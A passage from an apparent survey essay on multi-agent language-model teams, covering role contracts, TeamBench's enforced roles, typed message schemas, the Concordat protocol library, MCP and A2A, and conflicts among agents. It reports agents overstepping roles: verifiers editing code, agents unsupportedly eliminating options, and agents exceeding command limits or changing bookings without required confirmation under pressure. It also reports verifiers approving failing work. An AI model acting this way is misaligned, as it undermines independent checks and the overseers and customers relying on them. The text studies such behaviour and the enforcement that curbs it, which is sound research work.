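Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models as a service usually don't give. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, check the agents' messages instead. Each role has a contract that lists what it must and must not do. Software holds back every message, scores it for role drift, has a model rewrite it and scores it again before the other agents see it. The score is

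*E* = *D*ₒᵤₜ + *D*ₗₑₐₖ + 0.5*D*ₗᵢₙg + 0.75*D*ₗₒgᵢc

The first two terms use an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. *D*ₒᵤₜ measures how much of the embedding lies outside the agent's own role, and *D*ₗₑₐₖ measures how much lies inside other roles. *D*ₗᵢₙg covers kinds of statement the role forbids, such as delegating work, and *D*ₗₒgᵢc counts broken contract rules. In a pilot, messages that kept to their role averaged 0.36 and drifting ones 1.47. In one case, an executor announced that it would mark a request as approved in the team's shared memory. In the rewritten message, the executor waits for the verifier to confirm the approval and for another agent to make the entry.

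The method's largest gains came in teams of twelve agents running on at least five families of models. On EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows with permissions and approvals, teams using the method completed 76.4 percent of tasks, compared with 59.2 percent for prompted roles and 66.8 percent for a fixed workflow in the style of MetaGPT. When the experimenters asked an agent to do another's job, the method's rate was 70.8 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for prompted roles and 57.9 percent for the fixed workflow. The checks made each run about a third slower than with prompted roles.

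Role drift as measured by *E* also fell, but this is weak evidence because the method is designed to reduce *E*. The improvement in task success is more convincing, although some of it could have come from giving every message a second draft, regardless of the contract's content. However, success fell to 68.2 percent when Maliha and colleagues kept the rewriting but removed the term for the agent's own role, so the role information seems to matter.

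Success was 76.4 percent when the software only discouraged messages from overlapping with other roles, but 69.8 percent under the strictest version, which pushed messages completely clear of those roles. Planners and verifiers both have to reason and cite evidence, so some overlap is part of doing either job. Maliha and colleagues also acknowledge that a message can fit its role perfectly and still be false or unsafe.

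### A puzzle solved by breaking the rules

Overstepping might sometimes help a team succeed. In *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning*, Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir (2026) gave a team a logic puzzle about four houses, each with its own resident, colour, pet and drink. One of three agents had clues about equivalences, such as that Alice lives in the red house. Another had clues about positions, such as that Bob lives next to the dog, and the third had clues about exclusions, such as that David doesn't live in the first house. A language model acting as planner chose which agent to question next. The agents were supposed to rule out a possibility only if their own clues excluded it.

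Teams of language models solved the puzzle but broke this rule along the way. When Osama and colleagues replayed the runs, they found 4 eliminations that an agent's clues didn't support, and 89 percent of actions complied with the rule. In a version that stated the clues in a formal, logic-style notation, they found 12 such eliminations, and 81 percent of actions complied. They then replaced the three agents with programs in Prolog, a logic-programming language. The programs never broke the rule, but the team got stuck after five rounds of progress.

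The evidence that the team needed the violations to succeed is weak. It comes from one puzzle and a few representative runs, and the agents that complied were Prolog programs, not language models held to their roles.

The puzzle can also be solved without any violation. Shared facts place Bob in the second house and Carol in the third, so once the third agent rules David out of the first house, Alice must live there. The first agent can then infer that this house is red, and the remaining deductions work in much the same way. The Prolog team reached the right answer after Osama and colleagues added reviews of the planner's steps. The main problem was probably that the planner asked unhelpful questions, and the language models compensated by guessing.

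The guesses did no harm in a puzzle with a known answer. But in a team where role limits exist to keep a check independent, guessing would defeat their purpose, and anyone who judged the team by its success rate wouldn't notice.

### TeamBench and its three containers

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing whether agents coordinate or one of them does all the work. It has 851 task templates, which generate 931 instances. Of the templates, 650 come from bug reports in open-source projects such as Django and NumPy. The researchers wrote another 161 in which critical requirements appear only in the full specification. The remaining 40 involve data analysis or responding to system failures.

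Each agent runs in a separate container, a sealed environment with only the files its role may use. The planner reads the full specification but can't open the code. The executor edits and runs the code, but instead of the full specification it gets only a short brief and whatever the planner tells it. The verifier reads the specification, the code and the executor's test logs but can't change the code or run anything. It ends the task by writing a pass or fail verdict in a sign-off file. A script then grades the work on a series of checks. The partial score is the share of checks the work meets, and a pass requires all of them.

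To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues ran tasks under five conditions.

| Condition | Reads the full specification | Edits and runs code | Signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | The single agent | The single agent | The single agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | The single agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| No planner | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
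| No verifier | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

The gap between the solo and restricted scores shows how much the full specification is worth to a single agent. The Teamwork Necessity Index (TNI) is the share of this gap that a team recovers by passing the information between roles:

TNI = (*S*_team − *S*_restricted) / max(0.05, *S*_solo − *S*_restricted)

Suppose the solo agent scores 0.80 on a task, the restricted agent 0.40 and the team 0.70. The index is then (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.75, so the team has closed three quarters of the gap between the restricted and solo agents. A team that scored 0.90 would have an index of 1.25. One that scored 0.30 would have an index of −0.25 because it did worse than the restricted agent, which never saw the specification. The 0.05 keeps the index from becoming extreme when the gap is tiny, and the researchers leave tasks with gaps that small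 out of their summaries.

### Prompted roles against enforced ones

Kim and colleagues gave the same three roles to two kinds of team. In the prompted team, the agents shared their tools and conversation and differed only in their instructions. In the enforced team, each agent had its own container and its own history. The researchers ran both teams on 25 tasks with models from three companies, for about 150 runs per team.

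| | Prompted | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier tried to edit the code | 256 times | 72 times |
| Executor did its own planning | 261 times | 416 times |
| Average share of turns that broke a role rule | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The difference in pass rates is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although an experiment of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few points. Pass rates also don't show how enforcement changed the verifier's behavior. Its attempts to edit the code fell by more than two thirds, and the software refused the 72 that remained.

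With enforcement, the executor did much more planning. The two counts together fell only from 517 to 488, and the overall rate of violations hardly changed, so enforcement mostly changed which rules the agents broke. Permissions can block an edit but can't stop an agent from making its own plan, and an executor with only a brief and a few messages may also have more gaps to fill.

It is more worrying for a verifier to rewrite the code than for an executor to plan for itself, because the verifier ends up judging its own work. An executor that plans may duplicate effort or miss a requirement, but the verifier can still judge the result independently. On that view, trading the first kind of drift for the second was an improvement, even though the total number of violations barely changed.

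The experiment can't show whether the permissions or the separate histories made the difference. Kim and colleagues included a third kind of team with separate permissions and a shared conversation, which should have settled this, but 48 of that team's 150 runs are missing because one of the models hit a usage limit. The team's pass rate is 48.0 percent excluding the missing runs and 32.7 percent counting them as failures, so the researchers treat the result as inconclusive.

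### Where teams gained and where they lost

To see when a team helps, Kim and colleagues ran all five conditions on 155 tasks with one model, Gemini-3 Flash. On average, the full team scored 0.5 points higher than the solo agent, which is not a significant difference. When they sorted the tasks into fifths by the solo agent's score, the team scored 15.7 points higher than the solo agent in the lowest fifth and 8.8 higher in the next, but between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower in each of the upper three.

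The researchers conclude that structure helps a struggling agent and hinders one that is doing well. That is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. An agent's score varies from run to run, so the lowest fifth includes tasks on which the solo agent was unlucky, and almost any second attempt at those would do better. Likewise, the top fifth includes some lucky runs. Luck has a sizable effect, since in another part of the study 28.9 percent of results changed when the researchers repeated the task with a different random seed. Sorting the tasks by one solo run and measuring the gain against a second solo run would remove this bias.

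Results from a separate set of 90 tasks raise another doubt. The table shows pass rates for five of the thirteen models, counting runs that failed only because of their sign-off as passes.

| Model | Solo | Restricted | No planner | No verifier | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
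| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 23.3% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 14.4% | 27.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8 percent of tasks alone with the full specification and 27.8 percent as a team, but a single Sonnet agent that never saw the full specification also passed 27.8 percent. With GPT-5.4, the restricted agent beat the full team. Surprisingly, both models did much better alone when they had less information, so something about the solo runs with the full specification may have held them back. If so, comparing the team with those runs exaggerates what the team adds.

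The planner also contributed little. In the 155-task experiment, adding a planner to a team of an executor and a verifier raised the partial score by 2.4 points. One likely reason is that information got lost between the planner and the executor. Across 792 runs, Kim and colleagues found an average of 79 percent of the specification's critical terms in the planner's messages, but only 24 percent in the executor's commands and their output. The second figure understates how much got through, because an executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words. Still, the gap is large and fits the worry that narrow roles leave agents without information they need.

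Separate roles did help in five exploratory tasks where the planner had an analysis tool, such as a scanner for security flaws, and passed on its findings. Teams scored 60.6 percent on average, compared with 44.9 percent without the analysis and 36.7 percent for a solo agent. These roles added a capability, whereas the standard roles mostly divide up work that a single agent could do alone.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

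In TeamBench, Kim and colleagues assigned three small commercial models to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations, for a total of 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of these runs, the verifier left a valid verdict that they could compare with the grading script to assess the quality of the checking.

| Verifier | Approved failing work | Rejected passing work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% (140 of 233) | 0% (0 of 98) |
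| Gemini-3 Flash | 77% (87 of 113) | 19% (16 of 86) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% (157 of 432) | 3% (4 of 121) |
| All three | 49.4% (384 of 778) | 6.6% (20 of 305) |

The false-accept rate of 49.4 percent excludes the 942 runs with no valid verdict. Assuming all of those runs failed and counting each missing verdict as a rejection lowers the rate to 22.3 percent (384 of 1,720). This count is the most favorable to the verifier, since a verifier that gives no verdict hasn't caught anything. On tasks whose grading scripts had passed an extra audit, the rate was 38.7 percent, so faulty grading doesn't explain the result.

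The verifier's verdicts were somewhat informative. Of the 1,083 runs, 28 percent passed the grading script, compared with 43 percent of those the verifier approved and only 5 percent of those it rejected. A rejection was therefore strong evidence that something was wrong, but an approval was much weaker evidence that the work was sound. Anyone who released work whenever the verifier approved it would have released failing work more often than not.

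Kim and colleagues read the 384 false accepts and found some recurring errors. Haiku often approved work without looking at the executor's evidence, and Gemini tended to repeat the executor's claim that the work was complete. Sometimes the verifier tried to change the code instead of judging it. A verifier that runs on the same model as the executor may also miss the same problems.

The design of the role is partly to blame. TeamBench's verifier can't run the program or its tests, so it has to judge from the code and from logs that the executor chose to produce. A verifier could be allowed to run tests without being able to edit the code. The 49.4 percent figure comes from three small models in an unusually restricted role, and newer models that can run tests might do much better.

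People didn't do well as verifiers either. In 11 sessions, teams of three people worked under the same restrictions. The human verifier approved the work every time, but none of it passed every check when the researchers regraded it. They couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests, so a few of these submissions may have deserved to pass, and the median partial score was a respectable 0.83. In another 17 sessions, one person worked with two agents. The person approved the work in 16 of these sessions, typically after about three minutes, but 4 of the 17 submissions passed. Of the human teams' 32 survey responses about what had gone wrong, 14 mentioned missing information across roles and only 4 mentioned missed verification.

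### Whether a team is better off without its verifier

In the 155-task experiment, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) reanalysed TeamBench's published runs for six models on 28 tasks and found that teams without a verifier had pass rates 11 to 12 points lower. Both results can be true because the comparisons differ in several ways.

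Whether a verifier appears to help can depend on the measure. For example, ten submissions might each meet 80 percent of the checks, so none passes. If a verifier sends them all back, two might improve to 100 percent while the other eight drop to 70 percent because the executor breaks something while responding to the comments. The average partial score would fall from 80 to 76 percent, but the pass rate would rise from 0 to 20 percent.

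Kim and colleagues describe one harmful case, involving a bug in the web framework Django. The executor had written a patch that would have raised the score, but the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor broke one of the original tests while adding it. The researchers also attribute some of the losses to the verifier's own edits. But when roles are enforced, the verifier can't edit the code, so the damage it does must come from its feedback.

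The default grading script fails any run that lacks a valid sign-off file. In the condition without a verifier, no agent has permission to write that file, so a team can do flawless work and still fail. Its partial score suffers much less because the sign-off is only one of several checks.

Heng shows how large this effect can be in another comparison. Under the default rule, full teams passed 35.4 percent of runs and fully informed solo agents passed 15.9 percent, largely because the solo agents often didn't write the file. When Heng counted runs that failed only on the sign-off as passes, the rates were 36.0 and 31.1 percent, and the difference was no longer significant. Heng doesn't apply this explanation specifically to the verifier's loss of 11 to 12 points, so it is unclear how much of that loss comes from missing files.

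The effect of removing the verifier also depends on the model. The 155-task experiment used only Gemini-3 Flash, the least reliable verifier of the three that Kim and colleagues compared. On the 90-task set, which was scored without penalizing missing sign-offs, removing the verifier slightly improved Gemini-3 Flash's results and clearly improved GPT-5.4's, but it cut Haiku's from 28.9 to 1.1 percent and Sonnet's from 27.8 to 6.7 percent.

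The loss of a checker does not easily explain those two collapses, because the restricted agents had no checker either and passed about 30 percent. Across the other eleven models, the average pass rate was 18.3 percent without a verifier and 17.7 percent with one. Heng calls the reanalysis descriptive because the teams also differed in how much computation they used. The evidence suggests that this kind of verifier adds little on average and that its value depends heavily on the model.

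### What enforcement buys

When roles are enforced, an auditor can tell who did what without reading the conversation. In TeamBench's enforced teams, every change to the code came from the executor, and every verdict came from an agent that could not have written the code. With a prompted team, the auditor would have to search each run for moments when the verifier took over, and the pass rate would not show where to look. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, enforcing roles did not detectably lower the pass rate.

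Enforcement can also uphold limits that no single agent can keep alone. Heng gave TeamBench teams using gpt-6-sol, a much newer model, a shared limit of 20 commands on one task. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, with 57 to 72 commands each. Showing the agents a live count roughly halved the number of commands, but they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. When the software refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and the average partial score was 0.87, about the same as before. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier worked as well.

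Enforcing roles does not ensure that the verifier does its job well. Software can guarantee that the sign-off came from the verifier and that the verifier had not touched the code, but the verifier can still approve work without opening the logs. A clean separation could even make a weak check look trustworthy, because the record shows an independent reviewer approving each piece of work.

Software can require evidence before it accepts a sign-off. In the same experiments, Heng added a rule that a sign-off counts only if the verifier has approved the work and the task's visible test passes when the software runs it again. On a task that involved writing tests from a specification, bad sign-offs fell from five runs out of five to two. But they also fell to three when the software merely showed the agents the current state of the task, so the rule may have prevented only one. The team still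 depends on how well its verifier reads the specification to catch failures to meet requirements the visible test doesn't cover.

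## What typed messages guarantee and what they let through

Permissions control which files and tools an agent can use, while a typed interface controls what it can tell other agents by requiring every message to fit a fixed format. Huang and colleagues found very little malformed output, so the value of a typed interface depends on what its format can require beyond well-formed messages, and on what the format leaves out.

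### How software checks a message

The designer begins with a schema, a machine-readable description of what a message must contain. Schemas for agents usually describe JSON, a text format that gives every value a labelled field. In the invoicing example, the schema would require the planner's three fields (file, change and test) and might forbid any others. It might also accept only the names of the two source files in the file field and the names of existing tests in the test field.

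Software can apply the schema while the model is writing or after it has finished. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give each possible next token a probability. In constrained generation, software blocks every token that would break the schema and rescales the rest:

*P*′(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *Z* if the schema allows token *t*, and 0 if it doesn't

Here *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the planner has reached the file field, and each option is a single token. The model gives the printing code a probability of 0.6, the date reader 0.1 and a chatty opening such as "I think" 0.3. Blocking the chatty opening leaves *Z* = 0.7, so the printing code rises to 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 and the date reader to 0.14.

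With validation, software checks each message after the model finishes it. If the message fails the check, the software returns an error and lets the model try again, usually up to some limit. A specific error message makes the retry more useful. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, gives an example in *Tools* (2026), part of its specification. A travel tool rejects a past departure date with an error that states the rule and gives today's date.

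Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that blocking tokens can't make the right answer less likely, provided that the schema allows the right answer and the model's reasoning up to that point stays the same. The first condition can easily fail when a team uses narrow schemas. Suppose both invoicing files, the printing code and the date reader, need changes, and the planner gives "both" a probability of 0.6, the printing code alone 0.3 and the date reader alone 0.1. If the schema allows only one file, the planner will pick the printing code three times in four and the date reader otherwise. Either answer is wrong, but the message will look normal.

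Validation would reject "both" and log the rejection. The planner might still choose a single file on its second try, but a person reading the log could see that the form didn't suit the problem.

### Three faulty plans

Suppose again that the bug is only in the printing code. The table shows three ways in which the planner's message could be faulty.

| Planner's message | Kind of error | Type check |
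|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the test field | Form | Rejects it |
| Names the date reader as the file to change | Meaning | Accepts it |
| Fills in every field correctly but doesn't mention that the payment reminders use the same code and swap the date back | Omission | Accepts it |

In the third case, the executor will correct the invoices and unknowingly break the reminders. The planner may have known this would happen, but the form has no field for side effects. If the planner adds a "warning" field, a schema that forbids extra fields will reject the message, and the easiest fix is to delete the warning. The planner could instead put the warning in the free text of the "change" field, but the schema can't ensure that it does.

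A designer can turn some errors of meaning into errors of form. For instance, a list of valid file names catches a misspelled one, and software could run the chosen test and reject the plan if that test already passes. But no check of this kind can identify which file contains the bug, which is why the team needs a planner.

### Valid messages with the wrong content

If typed messages make a team safer, preventing format errors should reduce bad actions overall. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested this in a small pilot with one agent diagnosing software faults. They described the tools to the agent in prose, with schemas, or with schemas plus detailed error messages, and kept the information the same in all the descriptions.

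| Average per run | Prose | Schemas | Schemas and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the format | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that didn't advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Task success | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas cut format errors by about a third, but format errors and valid but unhelpful calls together rose from 6.3 to 6.8 per run. Some of that rise comes from how the calls were counted, since only a valid call can count as valid but unhelpful. The pilot used a model with half a billion parameters on eight tasks, and that model may have been too weak to solve them with any interface. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how much schemas help a capable model, but it shows that a large drop in format errors doesn't necessarily improve the result.

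A larger system produced a similar pattern. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) studied agents that search for signals to guide stock trading. Some agents propose signals and others evaluate them. A separate model forecasts the feedback several rounds ahead, so the team can skip rounds if the results pass a series of checks. The forecasting model received either typed records or free text with the same information. About 97.5 percent of the attempted skips passed with either format.

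In the typed version, the checks rejected 33 attempts, none of which was malformed. Six failed because the evaluators considered them too risky, and 27 because their signals performed poorly. The typed version didn't find better signals than the free-text version, which did better by some measures. Each version had only one run, so small differences mean little.

Because every typed record had an address, software could confirm, as it couldn't with free text, that forecasts went only to the agents proposing signals and never to the ones judging them. An evaluator that saw a forecast might be biased toward agreeing with it. Typing helped keep the evaluators independent, even though it didn't improve the team's results.

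### Messages that leave out what the reader needs

Omissions are harder to study because a researcher has to know what a message should have contained. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, solved this by inventing tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer. In one task, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one arrived, and the team must decide whether they match. If each message has only one field, for the probability of a match, both agents will correctly report 50 percent whatever they have seen. Their messages will be valid and honest but won't help the team decide.

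Chu and Shen measure this loss by comparing how much uncertainty remains after each kind of message:

loss = *H*(*Y* | reports) − *H*(*Y* | facts)

*Y* is the outcome, and *H* is the remaining uncertainty about it. For the connectors, the loss is 1 bit − 0 bits = 1 bit, which is all the information the team needed. In a harder version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave all 60.

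Probabilities can be a good choice. When three agents each read a separate sensor on the same machine, combining their probability reports properly lost nothing. The right message field depends on how the agents' information is related, which the designer has to work out before the task begins.

A second task tested whether agents should ask before sending. One agent had an error code and another had a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each code. With messages limited to 64 tokens in total, asking for the relevant entry gave 100 correct answers out of 100. Sending as much of the manual as would fit, one labelled entry at a time, gave 74. But when Chu and Shen encoded the manual more compactly, it all fitted, and one message did as well as a question and a reply in all 50 cases they tried.

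An agent that receives a complete message may still fail to find the fact it needs. With 1,024 entries, the compact manual fit within a 256-token limit, but the agent reading it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right when allowed eight times as many reasoning tokens. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers, but used about eight times as much total compute as the original one-message version. The evidence is weak, since it rests on only three mistakes.

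The format also allowed empty messages. The small model Gemma-4-E4B was supposed to pass on the error code, but it sent an empty message in 31 of 50 exchanges. Whenever both the code and the matching entry arrived, the final answer was right. Qwen3.5-9B made this mistake less often, but when it did, the agent reading the messages usually guessed with complete confidence and no error appeared. The larger Qwen3.5-27B always sent the code. A required field would have caught the empty messages, so designers can prevent some omissions if they know which fact is essential.

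Length limits caused other omissions. In a group discussion of the connector order, the first agent had three relevant facts and enough space for all of them, but its instructions limited it to two. The temperature requirement was missing from 46 of 60 discussions with the smaller Qwen model and 40 of 60 with the larger one. When agents had room for four facts each, both models answered every case correctly.

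Replies from tools can leave out important facts too. Suppose the invoicing team calls a tool that e-mails the corrected invoices, and the connection drops before the tool replies. Calling it again will send every customer a duplicate if the e-mails already went out, but doing nothing will leave customers without a correct invoice if they didn't. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases, so even a much better model could only guess.

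*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) describes two remedies. The tool can let the agent look up what happened, or it can make a repeated call harmless, for example by ignoring the duplicate request. In tests with three model families, interfaces that made repeated calls harmless reduced duplicate actions by 56.9 percentage points. Interfaces that let agents check the outcome reduced false reports about how a task had ended by 27.8 points, though this benefit varied widely between models.

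### Whether strict formats weaken reasoning

Typed messages might also do harm by distracting a model from the problem. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models to solve competition maths problems either with ordinary step-by-step reasoning or by filling in a long JSON form. The form had fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach, checking each step and giving the answer.

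| Model | Problems | Ordinary reasoning | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MATH-Hard | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MATH-Hard | 88.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | MATH-Hard | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AIME | 96.2% | 91.0% |

Haiku scored 80.7 percent when Fan asked for the same details in prose, so longer instructions explain only a small part of its drop. Much of the rest came from answers cut off by the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's score dropped just as much when Fan raised the limit fourfold, so the limit doesn't explain its drop. Opus's drop was 7 answers out of 133.

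In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found instead that Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose by one or two points on average when they asked for structured output. Fan's long form and tight length limit probably explain most of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues did find losses in all six open-weight models they tested, averaging up to 9 points. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt asked for the format, before any software blocked tokens.

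Nguyen and colleagues' experiments agree with the proof. When they kept the prompt and the output format the same, constrained generation matched or beat unconstrained generation. But *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that constraints cut a large model's first-try accuracy from 92.5 to 35 percent. This drop doesn't contradict the proof if the constraints also stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, since the proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same.

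That would also explain Fan's most extreme result. GPT-4o-mini solved 60 percent of the problems in free text but only 10 percent when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it filled in the call without working through the problem first. Agents often hand over work through tool calls. Letting the model reason freely before it fills in the form is a simple remedy that worked in several of these studies. With Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, it recovered 80 to 87 percent of the accuracy lost to Fan's form.

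Lost accuracy is a weak argument against using typed messages with recent models that can reason before they answer. The larger problem for a multi-agent system is that the next agent receives the planner's typed message but not its reasoning, so any information in that reasoning is lost unless the message has a field for it.

### Fixing the order of messages

A typed interface checks messages one at a time, so it would accept a well-formed request to release a repair even if the test had never run. A typed protocol also specifies which messages or actions may come next.

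Typed messages between agents are decades old. In the languages KQML and FIPA-ACL, each message stated its purpose with a "performative", a verb such as "request" or "inform", and rules governed how a conversation could unfold. According to *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), these languages remained largely in research prototypes, partly because they had no way to find agents or verify their identity across the internet. Programming-language researchers developed session types, which describe a whole exchange, such as "send a number, receive yes or no, end", and let software check that each program follows it. A related idea, typestate, makes the operations available on an object depend on its current state.

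Those methods check a program's code, which isn't possible with a language model. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that enforces the order while the model runs. The designer lists the states a task can be in, the tools available in each state and the state that each tool leads to. A refund agent, for example, starts with only a tool for checking the customer's identity. If the check fails, the task ends as "denied". If it succeeds, the agent gets a tool for proposing a refund. The proposal then goes to a person, and the task can reach "refunded" only if that person approves it.

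On each turn, Concordat works out the current state and shows the model only the tools allowed in that state. If the model calls any other tool, the library returns an error without running it. The model can make only one call at a time, so a second call can't run before the state changes. Each result ends with a list of the actions now available. Sikaroudi added this list after a model in an early trial began treating a result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer available.

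The library also checks the design before any agent runs. It rejects a protocol if some state is unreachable or has no route to an ending. If a developer builds a specialised agent from an existing one, the library rejects any shortcut around the original steps, such as an instant refund. Each agent has a budget for tokens and tool calls, and must give up part of it when handing work to another agent. These guarantees depend on the code being correct, though. An early version accepted negative budgets, which let an agent increase its own budget by handing over work.

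For the invoicing team, a protocol could withhold the release command until a test run had returned a pass. Unlike a verifier role alone, this would prevent some of the skipped checks recorded in MAST. It wouldn't help if the planner had chosen the wrong test.

### How Concordat performed under pressure

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before the agent changes a booking. Sikaroudi told the customers to resist the first request for confirmation with replies like "just do it and stop asking". The standard agent had the policy in its instructions. The Concordat agent also couldn't use any tool that changed a booking until the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

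| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the software that blocked changes and the measure of violations used the same definition of "yes". The standard Haiku agent broke the rule only when customers applied pressure, so a test with only cooperative customers would have made the written instruction look sufficient. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark also gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer had wanted.

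Neither difference in the number of runs passed is statistically significant, but Haiku's lower score with Concordat has a plausible explanation. It failed 13 runs that the standard agent passed, and in 11 of them it gave up and transferred the customer to a person. The protocol guaranteed that a legal route to an ending existed, but not that the agent would find the most useful one. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking politely for a "yes". The GPT-4.1 agent with these instructions transferred fewer customers than the standard agent, though the change of model makes it hard to know why.

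With Haiku, enforcement cost 7 to 12 percent less to run than the standard agent, probably because the model had fewer tool descriptions to read. With GPT-4.1, whose conversations grew longer under pressure, it cost 11 percent more.

The check for "yes" tests only the form of the reply, so it can misread consent. Sikaroudi notes that it would accept "yes, but not that one". The test protocol also had only two states, "chatting" and "confirmed", and didn't connect the "yes" to a particular change. After a customer agreed to a new seat, the protocol would not have stopped the agent from cancelling the flight. A button that confirms one specific change would fix both problems.

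The experiment involved one agent and a customer, not a team of agents. The mechanism should also work for a single agent's tools within a team, but Sikaroudi leaves protocols shared by several agents for future work.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

The most widely used standards cover only part of this. MCP types the calls between an agent and its tools. It had more than 400 million monthly downloads by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Each tool must publish a schema for its inputs, and the server that runs the tool must check those inputs. A schema for results is optional, but if a tool has one, its structured results must match it.

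MCP doesn't fix the order of calls. Since July 2026 it has had no sessions, so a server can't use the connection to track earlier steps. The list of tools may depend on the caller's permissions, but it may not change because of earlier requests. A server therefore can't reveal a refund tool because an identity check succeeded. It can reject a refund call made before the check, or the designer's own software can hide the tool from the model until then, as Concordat does.

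Agent2Agent (A2A) covers how agents hand work to each other, including agents from different companies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A standardises a card describing each agent, a task, the messages about it and the output. A2A also enforces some order. A task moves through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and an agent gets an error if it posts an update before creating the task or sends a message to a finished one.

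A2A messages can contain free text, files, links or structured data, and the protocol doesn't prescribe what a plan or a test report must include. It is designed for agents that can't see one another's tools, memory or plans. An agent that delegates the invoicing repair can therefore rely on the format of a "completed" status, but it must inspect the result to check whether the dates are right.

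## Conflict and conformity among agents

Agents can stay within their permissions and send only valid messages, yet still interfere with each other. In the free-form invoicing team, for example, two agents overwrite each other's repairs. This is emergent conflict, which arises from how agents interact even when each does its own work well. MAST has no category for overwritten work, so the evidence must come from other sources.

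| Kind of conflict | What happens | How fixed roles could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated work | Two agents do the same step | Each step has one owner |
| Contradictory edits | Agents overwrite or undo each other's changes | Only one agent can edit each file |
| Deadlock | Agents can't agree, or each waits for another to act | One agent has the right to decide or to assign work |
| Competition for a resource | Agents together demand more than there is | Each role has a fixed share |
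| Different goals | Agents pursue their own targets at the team's expense | Only if the designer gives the roles compatible targets |

The opposite danger is that agents agree too readily and adopt one another's mistakes. A remedy for conflict can make this worse. For example, giving one agent the final say ends a deadlock, but the others may then defer to it when it is wrong.

*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) tested both dangers. The study has 15 small scenarios, ranging from sellers setting prices to a medical team choosing a treatment. Most have between 3 and 10 runs per condition, and the models include GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are far behind today's best. The results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

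### Duplicated work and overwritten edits

In one scenario, an agent divided a market report about a new coffee shop among three workers. Either only that agent read the user's request, or the workers read it too. GPT-5 scored how much the workers' sections overlapped, with higher scores for more overlap. The table shows averages of three runs.

| User's request | Only the allocator reads it | Workers read it too |
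|---|---|---|
| Clear work for three agents | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Enough work for two agents | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Open-ended | 2.7 | 3.3 |

A narrower view seems to have reduced duplication, mainly when there was too little work for all three workers. The allocator could have left one idle but gave work to all of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that partly defined roles cause more trouble than either clear or very loose ones, because agents' attempts to adapt conflict with their assigned limits. But the surplus worker could also explain the same result.

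Anthropic had similar trouble with a research system in which a lead agent delegates searches. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the other agents duplicated work or left gaps unless the lead agent described each task in detail.

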